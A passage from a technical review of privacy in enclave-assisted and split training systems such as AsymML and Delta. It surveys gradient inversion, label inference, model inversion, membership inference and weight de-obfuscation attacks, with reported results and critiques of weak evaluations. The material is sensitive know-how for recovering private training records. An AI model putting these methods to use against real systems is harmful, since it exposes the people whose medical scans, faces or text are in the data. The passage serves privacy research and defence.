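Averaging or shuffling the gradients would not work, because the platform needs each user's own gradient to train its layers. *TL++* (2026), a related training system, explicitly assumes that the server has the labels. It also considers a U-shaped split, like Delta's, in which the server returns its scores and the data owners compute the loss themselves. The gradients they send back would still depend on the labels.

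A language model learns to predict the next word, so its labels are the private text itself. *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning in which the client keeps the first six and last five layers and a server runs the rest. The server knows the public model that training started from, but not the client's updated layers. It searches for the text that best explains the gradients it receives. Each record has its own gradient, so the server can attack the records in a batch one at a time. On three models and three datasets, the recovered text scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original that is 1 for identical texts.

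Niu and colleagues used Delta to train models only on images. If they used it in the same way to train a language model to predict the next word, the GPU would have o − y for every word, and an attacker could read the text from those values without a search.

### When the label is the secret

*Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, gives a cancer diagnosis as an example of a label. An attacker who obtains the label and can connect it to a patient learns about that patient's condition without seeing the medical record. In split learning, the two parties match their records before training, so a platform that infers a purchase, for example, knows who made it.

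On Delta's GPU, a record is a set of noisy bits with a label. An attacker who cannot identify the patient learns little more than how common each diagnosis is in the dataset. The attacker can link a label to a patient if, for example, the records follow the order of an upload log, or the attacker has a copy of a scan and can match it to its residual. In face recognition, the label may itself identify the person.

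Some labels are already public. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), Rao, Hawkins and colleagues protect only the inputs and leave the labels public. Their network reached 88.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, compared with 78.37% for the best earlier method. Their examples of public labels include product ratings that users post and chest X-ray diagnoses, which may be available in public health registries. The X-ray example is less convincing, because a registry can publish diagnoses without revealing whose they are.

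For a picture of a frog, the main risk is that the label helps an attacker reconstruct the picture. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* measured this on VGG-16 and ImageNet by reconstructing the features that enter the first fully connected layer. With 256 pictures per batch, knowing the labels raised the similarity between one method's reconstruction and the true features from 0.614 to 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match. However, another method that doesn't use labels reached 0.919, so knowing the labels improved the attacker's best result only slightly. With 16 pictures per batch, it raised the best result from 0.964 to 1.000.

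### Training on noisy labels

Label smoothing, a common training technique, replaces the 1 and the 0s in y with less extreme values, but it doesn't hide the label. With three classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the attacker's subtraction gives (0.033, 0.933, 0.033), where the largest value still identifies the second class. Smoothing also does little against attacks that recover the input. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered every token of 16-token texts at all the smoothing levels it tested, from 0.1 to 0.4.

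Randomised response sometimes replaces the label with a wrong one. Liu and Ding (2026), in *BlockRR*, describe how it achieves label differential privacy, which applies the usual inequality to datasets that differ in a single label. With K classes, the method keeps the true label with probability

$$\Pr[\tilde{y} = y] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. With ten classes, it keeps 86% of the labels at ε = 4 but only 23% at ε = 1.

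Delta could train its residual model on such labels while the main model uses the true ones inside the enclave. An attacker on the GPU would then learn only the randomised labels, plus any small trace of the true labels that reaches the residuals through the backbone. The enclave would have to randomise each label once and store the result. If it drew a new label on every pass at ε = 1, the true label would appear about 23 times in 100 passes and each of the others about 9 times, so the attacker could pick the most frequent one. Nobody seems to have tested this version of Delta.

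Randomising labels does the most harm for rare classes. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and the enclave randomises a yes-or-no diagnosis at ε = 1. It flips 27% of the labels, so the residual model is trained on about 36 healthy patients marked as sick for every sick patient marked correctly.

One variant of randomised response outputs only the most common classes, which can remove a rare diagnosis from the training labels. BlockRR treats common and rare classes differently to avoid this. On unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, Liu and Ding found that it gave a better balance between overall accuracy and average accuracy per class for ε up to 3. From ε = 4 upwards, BlockRR is the same as ordinary randomised response.

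Label differential privacy does not stop an attacker from inferring the label from the record itself. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes attacks that infer labels from activations alone. A trained model can also help detect wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the gradient of a mislabelled example resembles that of its true class, even after the network has learned the wrong label. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, their method rated a wrong label as more suspect than a correct one about 95% of the time. They designed the method to clean up datasets, but an attacker on Delta's GPU could compute the same kind of gradients for the residual model. Delta's noisy bits would probably make the method less accurate.

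Tests of label privacy also depend on prior knowledge. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) estimates ε by measuring how well an attacker can tell real labels from synthetic ones. On synthetic data, its estimates for randomised response were close to the theoretical value, but when the synthetic labels came from a distribution shifted by 0.01, the estimate fell to nearly 0, although the theoretical ε was as high as 4.

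### Changing the gradient instead

A system can also keep the true labels and add noise to the gradients it sends. Li, Sun and colleagues proposed Marvell, which shapes this noise to limit what the best possible attacker could learn. It gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than the simpler kinds of noise they tried.

Gradient Mirage, a defence designed for language models, computes the outgoing gradient from only some of the words, multiplies each word's contribution by a random factor, and randomly changes the gradient's direction. The client still trains its last layers on every word. Miao and colleagues compared it with other defences on a dataset of programming instructions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

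| Defence | Llama-3-8B: text recovered | Llama-3-8B: perplexity | DeepSeek-LLM-7B: text recovered | DeepSeek-LLM-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.44 | 1.00 | 4.38 |
| Removing most gradient entries | 1.00 | 5.29 | 0.99 | 5.39 |
| Gaussian noise, ε = 10,240 | 0.56 | 4.67 | 0.74 | 5.00 |
| Gradient Mirage, stricter setting | 0.20 | 4.45 | 0.07 | 5.30 |
| Training only the client's last layers | – | 4.83 | – | 5.44 |

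Gradient Mirage barely degrades Llama-3. On DeepSeek, it removes most of the benefit of training the server's layers, since training only the client's last layers gives a perplexity just 0.14 higher than training with Gradient Mirage.

The Gaussian noise still allowed substantial recovery at an ε far too large to guarantee anything useful, and training became unstable at much smaller values. Gradient Mirage's stricter setting has an ε of 512, but here ε limits how well an attacker can distinguish two gradient directions, in proportion to the angle between them. Because this indicates little about how well the text is protected, the evidence for Gradient Mirage comes from the attacks that Miao and colleagues tried. One of these attacks estimated the random scaling and recovered hardly more text than the standard attack.

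## Public data and public models as prior knowledge

A label narrows the search for a private record to one class. To reconstruct the record, an attacker also needs to know roughly what such records look like, and can learn this from public data and public models. Their usefulness depends largely on how closely they resemble the private data, and AsymML's threat model does not specify how close that resemblance is.

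### From weak to strong priors

The weakest prior requires no data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so an attacker can reject any guess that looks like random noise. The table lists this prior and four stronger ones.

| Prior knowledge | How an attacker might get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of natural images | Needs no data | Rules out guesses that look like static |
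| Public images of the same classes | Searching the web | The typical look of each class |
| Data from the same distribution | Another hospital with the same scanners and similar patients | Typical framing, contrast and noise, and how common each class is |
| Part of the target dataset | A leak, or records the attacker contributed | Real examples of private records |
| The public model that the private one started from | Downloading it | Approximate values of hidden weights |

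Unlike the other priors, the public model concerns the network's weights. It contains no private records, but fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data, usually changes the weights only slightly. An attacker who has the original model therefore usually starts with a close approximation of the fine-tuned weights.

How much public pictures help an attacker also depends on the system. AsymML's first layer decomposes the picture itself with a published method, so an attacker can decompose any public picture the same way, add noise of the same size, and collect as many pairs of pictures and noisy residuals as they like. A network trained on these pairs could learn to guess a picture from its residual. An attacker on Delta cannot produce such pairs directly, because Delta's residuals depend on the weights of its private backbone.

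### AsymML's public set

Niu and colleagues write 𝒳ₜ for the private training set and 𝒳ₚ for the attacker's public set. The two sets must not overlap, but they may contain objects with similar labels. The attacker's prior knowledge is then

$$\mathcal{Z}_p = \{\mathcal{X}_p,\; \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{X}^{(U)})\}, \qquad \mathcal{X}_p \cap \mathcal{X}_t = \varnothing$$

where ℳ adds the noise to the residuals. This definition counts the noisy residuals as prior knowledge, although the attacker reads them from the GPU. Only 𝒳ₚ is something the attacker brings along.

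Niu and colleagues simulated this attacker by splitting CIFAR-10 into two parts. They trained the target network on one part and used the other as the public data on which the attacker trains an image generator.

This split gives the attacker an unusually good match for the private data. In the threat model, the attacker looks for relevant images online, but the split provides data from the same distribution. Both parts come from one collection, so they share the same resolution, cropping style and labelling rules, and a random split also gives them similar class proportions. Someone who downloaded photographs of ships and frogs would have to guess all of this. The match could be even closer in other datasets, because the rule against overlap applies to records. If a hospital has several scans of each patient, a random split can put scans of the same patient on both sides.

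If a competent attack fails even when the attacker's data closely matches the target's training data, an attacker with ordinary web images would probably fail too. But a successful attack doesn't show how well it would work with a poorer match. Dividing one dataset between the attacker and the target also leaves fewer records for training the target network. Networks tend to memorise more when they have less data, which can make membership inference easier than it would be against a network trained on the full dataset.

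Using two separate datasets would better simulate an attacker who searches online for public data. STL-10, for example, contains larger photographs and shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. An experimenter could run the attack with half of CIFAR-10 as the public set, then with STL-10, and compare the results to see how much the attack depends on the public data matching the private data. Niu and colleagues report results only for the split CIFAR-10.

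### Priors in gradient inversion

Many wrong pictures can produce nearly the same gradients as the right one. Later gradient inversion attacks therefore add a penalty for guesses that conflict with the attacker's prior knowledge:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; D(x, y) + \lambda\, R(x)$$

D measures the mismatch between the gradients, R measures how implausible the guess is, and λ sets the balance between them. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (November 2026) reviews related work that includes several choices of R.

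An attacker needs only general knowledge of images to use total variation. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row with the values (5, 5, 6, 6) has a total variation of 1, while (5, 9, 2, 6) has 15. If both rows fit the gradients equally well, the attacker chooses the first.

An attack called GradInversion uses batch normalisation. Each batch normalisation layer stores a running mean and variance for every channel, which summarise the data that the network has seen. The attacker computes the same statistics for the guessed pictures and penalises the differences:

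$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x) = \sum_l \left( \lVert \mu_l(x) - \mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma^2_l(x) - \sigma^2_l \rVert \right)$$

Here μₗ and σₗ² are the stored values of layer l. This works only if the network has such layers and the attacker can read their stored values. AsymML's attacker has the model's parameters, but Niu and colleagues do not specify whether these include the stored values.

GIAS uses a stronger prior, an image generator G that someone has already trained. The attacker searches for an input z to the generator instead of searching for the pixels directly:

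$$\min_{z,\,y}\; D(G(z), y)$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, while z may have only about a hundred, so the search is much easier. Every result also looks realistic. But the generator can only produce pictures similar to those it was trained on. If the private picture is too different, the attack may return a sharp picture of something else, and an attacker who has never seen the original may not notice.

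The November 2026 paper points out that training such a generator usually takes data with the same distribution as the private data, or a similar one. This limits the attack when the two distributions differ substantially. Two newer methods are less sensitive to the difference. GIFD also adjusts the features inside the generator, which lets it reconstruct images less like the generator's training data, though it still needs a generator suited to the subject. GI-PIP trains an anomaly detector on a small auxiliary dataset and penalises guesses that the detector scores as unusual. According to the November 2026 paper, both methods relax the assumption that the attacker has similar data but do not remove it. The paper's experiments exclude generators and batch normalisation statistics, so they do not measure how quickly these become less useful as the distributions diverge.

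Its own attack works without any data from the private distribution, relying on a property of fully connected layers. Dividing a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a mixture of the B inputs in the batch, with weights that add up to 1:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \alpha_{j,i}\, x^{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{B} \alpha_{j,i} = 1$$

Suppose a batch has two pictures, which contribute 0.3 and 0.1 to a unit's bias gradient. Dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives 0.75 times the first picture plus 0.25 times the second. Another unit gives a different mixture, but both mixtures lie on the straight line through the two pictures. With B pictures in the batch, enough units determine a flat space of B − 1 dimensions that contains them all. The attack penalises guesses outside this space, or searches only inside it.

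The researchers tested this on a network with three fully connected layers, using Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They measured results with LPIPS, a score of perceived difference that is 0 for identical pictures. With batches of 128 and leaky ReLU, the best version of the attack scored 0.092, compared with 0.406 for gradient matching with total variation alone. With ordinary ReLU, its best score was only 0.664, because at most ten units in the second layer were active, too few to determine the space. An older method that also needs no data resembling the private data scored 0.275 with ordinary ReLU.

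Gradients can therefore give an attacker some of the information that would otherwise have to come from public data. The method reconstructs pictures directly only if the network's first layer is fully connected. On VGG-16, it recovers only the features that enter a later layer, and an attacker would still have to reconstruct the picture from them.

### Public models and the layers a GPU exposes

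The strongest evidence on public models comes from systems that protect models after training. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, studied models that companies install on their customers' devices. The attacker is the customer, who wants to copy the model or find out whose records the company trained it on. To prevent this, the company keeps part of the model in an enclave and runs the rest on the device's GPU. Developers of such systems had generally assumed that the exposed part gives an attacker little more than the ability to query the model.

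Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with an attacker who downloads a public model of the same or an equivalent architecture. The attacker replaces its layers with the exposed ones and keeps the public weights where the private ones are hidden. The attacker then sends the protected model fewer than 1% as many pictures as its training set contains, and trains the copy on the labels it returns. For membership inference, the attacker uses the copy's confidence scores, because the protected model outputs only labels.

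They attacked five designs on three networks and four datasets. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would score 1% in the first column of results and 50% in the second. TEESlice is their own design.

| Design | Kept in the enclave | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 81.1% |
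| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of the weights, ReLU layers | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers; the GPU gets disguised weights | 78.5% | 83.7% |
| TEESlice | Everything trained on private data, non-linear layers | 10.9% | 50.0% |
| Full protection | Whole model | 15.4% | 50.0% |

Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, copies of models protected by the five older designs were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as a copy of a fully hidden model, compared with 4.3 times for copies of an unprotected model.

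The attacker has the public model even when the enclave hides everything, but on CIFAR-100 the public model alone produced a copy with only 15.4% accuracy. Most of the attacker's gain therefore comes from the exposed layers, with the public model standing in for the hidden ones. The public model probably helps least against DarkneTZ, because its last layer usually distinguishes a different set of classes.

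Hiding more layers helps, but the amount needed is hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues moved AlexNet's layers into the enclave one by one, starting from the output, they had to hide the whole network to stop copying on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, hiding layers that accounted for 39% of the computation was enough.

The TEESlice paper attributes the leak in older designs to the order of their steps. They train the whole model on private data and then decide what to hide, by which time every layer contains some private information. TEESlice divides the model first, using a public model as the backbone and never training it on private data. Small added layers, called slices, connect the backbone's layers and learn from the private data. An algorithm then repeatedly removes a group of the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary model.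 The slices run in the enclave, and the GPU computes only the backbone's linear layers, on masked inputs.

TEESlice kept about 5% of the computation in the enclave on average and ran 6 to 47 times faster than a fully hidden model. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained from the larger backbone. The loss was larger for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8%.

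*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the work with more experiments and obtained similar results. Copies of partly hidden models were 3.9 to 4.6 times as accurate as copies of fully hidden ones. The paper also adapted TEESlice to large language models, using small trainable matrices as the private slices.

These studies concern the secrecy of deployed models' weights, so their results do not carry over directly to training. AsymML's attacker may have all the weights already and has no hidden layers to rebuild. In a survey, Li and colleagues list AsymML's unencrypted internal features as a limitation, but AsymML is not among the five designs that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

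Delta hides the weights of its backbone and main model. If a user started the backbone from a public model, an attacker could download that model and compute approximate residuals for any public picture. This would give the attacker the training pairs it otherwise lacks. Training the backbone only on public pictures would close a gap in Delta's privacy theorem, but it could also give the attacker the exact backbone. Only the noise would then protect the residuals.

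Disguising the weights also fails when the attacker has the public original. Many systems shuffle the columns of a weight matrix and multiply each column by a secret number, but neither step changes a column's direction. If fine-tuning turns the public column (3, 4) into (3.1, 4) and the enclave doubles it to (6.2, 8), it still points almost the same way as the original. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to match disguised columns with public ones. Its attack, ArrowMatch, undid the disguises with over 98% accuracy. The paper also proposes a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that vector from the exposed weights and removes it, matching at least 99.92% of the columns without querying the protected model. *Understanding the Security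 Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks ArrowCloak and several related schemes with one general attack. It proposes a stronger disguise but does not test it against an attack designed for it.

### Data beyond the attacker's reach

In their evaluation of Delta, Niu and colleagues found that membership inference worked less well when the attacker had 5,000 known samples instead of 10,000. They conclude that the attack depends heavily on access to part of the target data. In practice, they argue, an attacker may have no access to the private data and so be unable to estimate the target distribution. Such attacks can then easily fail.

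Niu and colleagues gave the attacker part of the CIFAR-100 training set and trained Delta on the rest, so the attacker had data from the same distribution but none of the private records. The attack was weaker when the attacker had less of this data. The experiment does not show how well the attack would work with public images from another source, which an attacker without access to the private collection would probably use.

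A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance is also hard to verify. A hospital cannot check what a GPU operator has seen, and the operator may also serve other hospitals. Someone who stores Delta's residuals today can attack them years later, when better public datasets and generators are available, and the hospital cannot take the residuals back. Delta's differential privacy bound holds whatever the attacker knows, but it is weaker than stated, so users may be relying on the attacker's ignorance more than they realise.

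The assumption that an attacker lacks this knowledge is more realistic for some data than for others. Scans of a rare disease, taken with an unusual machine, may have no close public equivalent, and Delta's argument is most convincing there. It is less convincing for chest X-rays, because large public collections exist and chests look much alike. Even so, a good prior for chests in general may not reveal what is private about a particular patient's X-ray. A generator trained mostly on healthy lungs might reconstruct the ribs and heart correctly but leave out a tumour.

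An attacker always has a strong prior for text. Anyone can get the vocabularies of public language models, and BERT's has only about 30,000 entries, few enough for attacks such as DAGER to check each one. Public language models also indicate which words are likely to follow one another, and private models often start from a public one. Names and account numbers are harder to guess from context, but they are made of the same public tokens, so an attack that tests tokens against the gradients can still find them.

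## Model inversion and membership inference built on these assumptions

Niu and colleagues simulated the attackers in their threat models to test AsymML and Delta against model inversion, and Delta also against membership inference. Both inversion tests adapt an attack that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Secret Revealer* for ordinary networks with no enclave. This is a different team from the one behind TEESlice.

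### The original attack

The attacker has a complete face recognition network and wants to know what someone in its training set looks like. The obvious method, adjusting the pixels of a picture until the network assigns it to that person, usually produces patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer, although the network classifies them as that person with high confidence.

Zhang and colleagues avoid such patterns by searching only among realistic pictures. They train two networks on public photographs of other people. A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and a discriminator D scores how real a picture looks. The attacker then searches for the z whose picture the target network most confidently assigns to the chosen person.

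In a test with 1,000 people, an independent classifier recognised the right person in 28% of the reconstructions from a VGG-16 and 44% of those from a ResNet-152. Pixel search scored 0% on both. The public photographs didn't show any of these people, so the identifying features must have come from the target network.

The attacker may also have a damaged copy of the private picture, which the generator takes as a second input. The attack succeeded in 43 to 51% of cases with a blurred copy, and in 78 to 82% with a copy missing the centre of the face. A control that filled in the picture from public data, without using the target network, succeeded in 6% and 34% of cases respectively. AsymML's noisy residual can serve as the damaged copy.

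### How AsymML's version trains its generator

The attack on AsymML trains a generator and discriminator on public images, gives the generator noisy residuals as input, and uses the labels and the target network to guide the search.

Niu and colleagues' generator has two branches. The first takes the first layer's noisy residual, which has three 32 × 32 channels, and reduces it to 128 small feature maps with five convolutions. The second turns z into feature maps of the same size. A decoder merges the two and enlarges the result into a colour picture.

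The first stage of the attack trains both networks with the objective

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_p}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D\!\left(G(z, \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{X}^{(U)}))\right)\right]$$

As before, 𝒳ₚ is the public set and ℳ(𝒳(U)) is the noisy residuals. The discriminator learns to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator learns to reduce that difference.

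However, the discriminator receives only the finished picture, so a generator that made no use of the residuals and drew realistic pictures from z alone would satisfy the objective just as well. The original attack handles this better when part of a picture is missing, because a second discriminator checks patches along the edge of the missing region, so the new part has to fit the known pixels.

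Zhang and colleagues also reward the generator for variety:

$$\max_G\; \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

Here F gives the target network's internal features for a picture. Without this term, the generator may produce pictures that all have similar features, so the target network can't be used to find the best z. AsymML's published objective leaves the term out.

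### How it searches for a picture

In the second stage, the attacker keeps both networks fixed and searches for

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z\; L_{\mathrm{prior}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{id}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{prior}} = -D(G(z)), \qquad L_{\mathrm{id}} = -\log \mathcal{M}_t(G(z))$$

ℳₜ(G(z)) is the probability that the target network gives to the private picture's true label when it is shown the guess, G(z). The prior loss penalises unrealistic guesses, and the identity loss penalises guesses that the target network assigns to another class. If the label is "frog", the identity loss is 2.3 when the network gives the guess a 10% chance of being a frog, and 0.1 when it gives a 90% chance.

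The residual affects this search only through the generator's first branch. Neither loss measures how closely a guess's residual resembles the observed one, although the attacker could make this comparison by decomposing each guess with AsymML's own method.

### What the scores mean

Niu and colleagues report three measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two pictures pixel by pixel:

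$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference. Identical pictures have an infinite PSNR. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The third measure is how often the target network assigns a reconstruction to the original's true class.

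The table also includes Niu and colleagues' results for Delta, for which they do not report PSNR.

| Target | Residuals the attacker receives | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy on target network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsymML, VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | With noise | 9.43 | 0.12 | 10.74% | 10% |
| AsymML, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | With noise | 9.31 | 0.09 | 10.56% | 10% |
| Delta, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Bits without noise | – | 0.18 | 6.75% | 1% |
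| Delta, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Bits with noise | – | 0.09 | 2.13% | 1% |
| Delta, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | – | 0.08 | 1% | 1% |

AsymML's PSNR values are so low that the reconstructions were hardly closer to the originals than unrelated photographs. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker who always guessed a plain picture in the dataset's average colour would have a mean squared error of about 0.063, or a PSNR of 12. Picking another CIFAR-10 picture at random would double the error and give a PSNR of about 9.

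When Niu and colleagues left out AsymML's noise, the reconstructions looked slightly better. They show examples of these but report no scores.

### Why AsymML's result is weak evidence

The accuracy on the target network suggests that the similarity scores are low because the attack itself didn't work, rather than because AsymML hides the pictures well.

The search maximises the target network's confidence in the true label. AsymML does not prevent this, because its attacker has all the weights and can compute every derivative the search needs. The attacker should therefore easily find pictures that the network assigns to the right class, even if they look nothing like the private ones. Zhang and colleagues report that pixel search found such pictures, although they were meaningless. The attack on AsymML ended at 10.74%, where guessing gives 10%, so it failed at its own objective.

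There are several possible reasons. Niu and colleagues ran 200 search steps per batch, while Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 from each of five random starting points and kept the best result. Zhang and colleagues also set the weight on the identity loss, λ, to 100, but the AsymML paper doesn't report its value. If λ was small, the search may have mostly made the pictures look realistic. The generator may also have produced too little variety.

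Niu and colleagues don't report running the same attack on an ordinarily trained network, a test that would have helped settle the question. If the attack had also ended near 10% there, the result would not be evidence about AsymML.

There is also little reason to expect AsymML to stop inversion attacks that don't need the residuals. Its noise protects the residuals, but the trained network is still almost as accurate as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues prove, under their definitions, that a network is more exposed to inversion when its predictions depend more on the sensitive features. Their attack on digit classifiers trained with differential privacy also did better than a control that used only public data, even at ε = 0.1, because differential privacy hides individual records but not what a class typically looks like.

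Learning what a class typically looks like is a serious leak when each class is one person. It matters much less for CIFAR-10, where a convincing image of a frog reveals little about any of the thousands of frog images in the training set. The residual could let the attack target a particular picture, but the published version hardly uses it.

### Delta's inversion test

Delta's attacker doesn't have the backbone or the main model, so the attack uses the public residual model in the identity loss:

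$$z^{*} = \arg\min_z\; L_D(G(z)) + \lambda\, L_{\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{res}}}(G(z))$$

L_D penalises unrealistic pictures, and the generator takes the stored bits as its second input.

This test has better controls than AsymML's. Without noise, the attack's accuracy was almost seven times chance, so the attacker could use the residuals. Noise removed most of this advantage, leaving the SSIM only 0.01 above its value without residuals. Accuracy with noise was 2.13%, still about twice chance, but Niu and colleagues don't report how many pictures they tested, so it's unclear whether that difference is meaningful.

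But the attack itself is still weak. Without residuals, its accuracy on the target network is exactly chance. The original attack scored far above chance with only public pictures and the target network. Delta's attacker may have had a harder task, because the residual model learns from noisy bits and may hold little information about what the classes look like. The search may also have failed, as it probably did for AsymML.

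Another problem with the formula is that it feeds the generated picture to the residual model, which accepts only the 64 channels of bits that come out of the backbone and the decomposition. The attacker has no backbone to produce them, and the paper doesn't explain how the experiment did. It may have used the private backbone, which the attacker doesn't have under Delta's threat model, or a substitute, in which case the result depends on how good the substitute was.

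Niu and colleagues ruled out some attacks because they need the full network's predictions, including the one in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*. In that 2021 paper, Chen, Kahla and colleagues wrote that existing attacks on deep networks had "large room for performance improvement" and designed a generator specifically for inversion. The Delta test therefore relies on an attack that researchers had set out to improve two years earlier.

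### Delta's membership test

*Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that networks reach near-perfect accuracy on their training data because they strongly memorize it. The ML-Leaks attack (2019) uses the traces this memorization leaves in the network's confidence scores. The attacker collects the network's scores for records whose membership in the training data is known, then trains a second network on them to tell members from non-members.

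Niu and colleagues applied ML-Leaks to the scores of Delta's residual model. They set aside 5,000 or 10,000 pictures from the CIFAR-100 training set as the attacker's public data and trained Delta on the rest. The table gives the attack's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of members that the attack identifies with the share of pictures it labels as members that actually are.

| Attacker's samples | Noise on residuals | Accuracy | F1 |
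|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | ε = 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | None | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | ε = 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The noise lowered the accuracy by four or five percentage points. It isn't clear how far the remaining accuracy is above chance, because the paper doesn't give the proportion of members in the test data. With an even split, an attack with the third row's accuracy of 0.60 could reach an F1 score of at most about 0.71, by finding every member and labelling 80% of the non-members as members. The third row's F1 is 0.73, so members must make up at least 52% of the data, even after allowing for rounding. Always answering "member" would then be right at least 52% of the time, so the accuracy of 0.55 in the last row may be barely better than chance.

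Raising the attacker's share from 5,000 to 10,000 samples also cuts Delta's training set from 45,000 pictures to 40,000, so the comparison changes two things at once.

Even without noise, the attack was much less accurate than membership inference can be on this kind of network. In the tests of partly hidden models described earlier, an attack on an unprotected ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was 82.8% accurate. The set-ups differ, and Delta's residual model may memorise less because it never receives the main part of each picture, but a weak attack could also explain the low accuracy.

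Average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 20 of the 1,000 people in a training set with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Tested on these 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A better measure is how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as one in a thousand.

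Carlini and colleagues use this measure in an attack that compares a network's confidence in one record with the confidence of many similar networks, some trained with the record and some without it. Niu and colleagues cite the attack but did not run it because they considered it susceptible to noise. That reason is not convincing without a test, because the attacker can add the same kind of noise when training the comparison networks.

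The test also leaves out a question specific to Delta, which is whether the GPU's operator can tell whose picture a set of training bits came from. The operator already knows that every set used for training belongs to a member. To find out whether a particular patient is in the dataset, the operator has to link a known scan to one of the stored residuals, or run the scan through the private backbone and examine the residual model's scores.

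### Why AsymML's exclusion doesn't hold

Niu and colleagues did not test AsymML against membership inference. They argue that attacks based on output probabilities fail because the enclave protects the logits. But their own inversion attack assumes access to the target network, and the attack's identity loss includes that network's output probabilities.

Keeping the logits in the enclave prevents an attacker from reading the scores that private pictures receive during training. But membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has. Someone with a patient's scan can get its scores by running it through a copy of AsymML's weights on another machine.

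An attacker who lacks the stored batch normalisation statistics could estimate them by passing a few thousand similar public pictures through the network.

AsymML needs a membership test at least as much as Delta does, because AsymML's attacker has the entire trained network rather than only part of one. If the training pictures were their usual size, that attacker could also match a known picture directly to its noisy residuals.

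### What inversion attacks achieve in 2026

Inversion attacks have improved greatly since 2019, and researchers now have direct evidence that weak attacks can make defences look effective. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) retests nine published defences, an undefended network and three networks trained with common techniques that can affect privacy. The attacker in these tests has the network's weights, plenty of public data and a modern face generator.

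They changed only two settings of a standard attack, its loss function and its learning rate, which they raised tenfold. One of the new losses shows how a small change can help. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the target class's logit is p − 1, where p is the network's confidence in that class. As p approaches 1, the derivative vanishes and the search stalls. The new loss moves the target value from 1 to about 1.05:

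$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c - q_c, \qquad q_c = 1.05 - \frac{0.05}{C}$$

Here o_c is the logit of class c and C is the number of classes. The derivative can no longer reach zero, so the search keeps improving the image even when the network's confidence is close to 100%.

The table shows the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier assigned to the right person. The networks are ResNet-152s trained on FaceScrub, a set of face photographs. "Adapted attack" means whichever of the standard and modified attacks worked best.

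| Network | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% |

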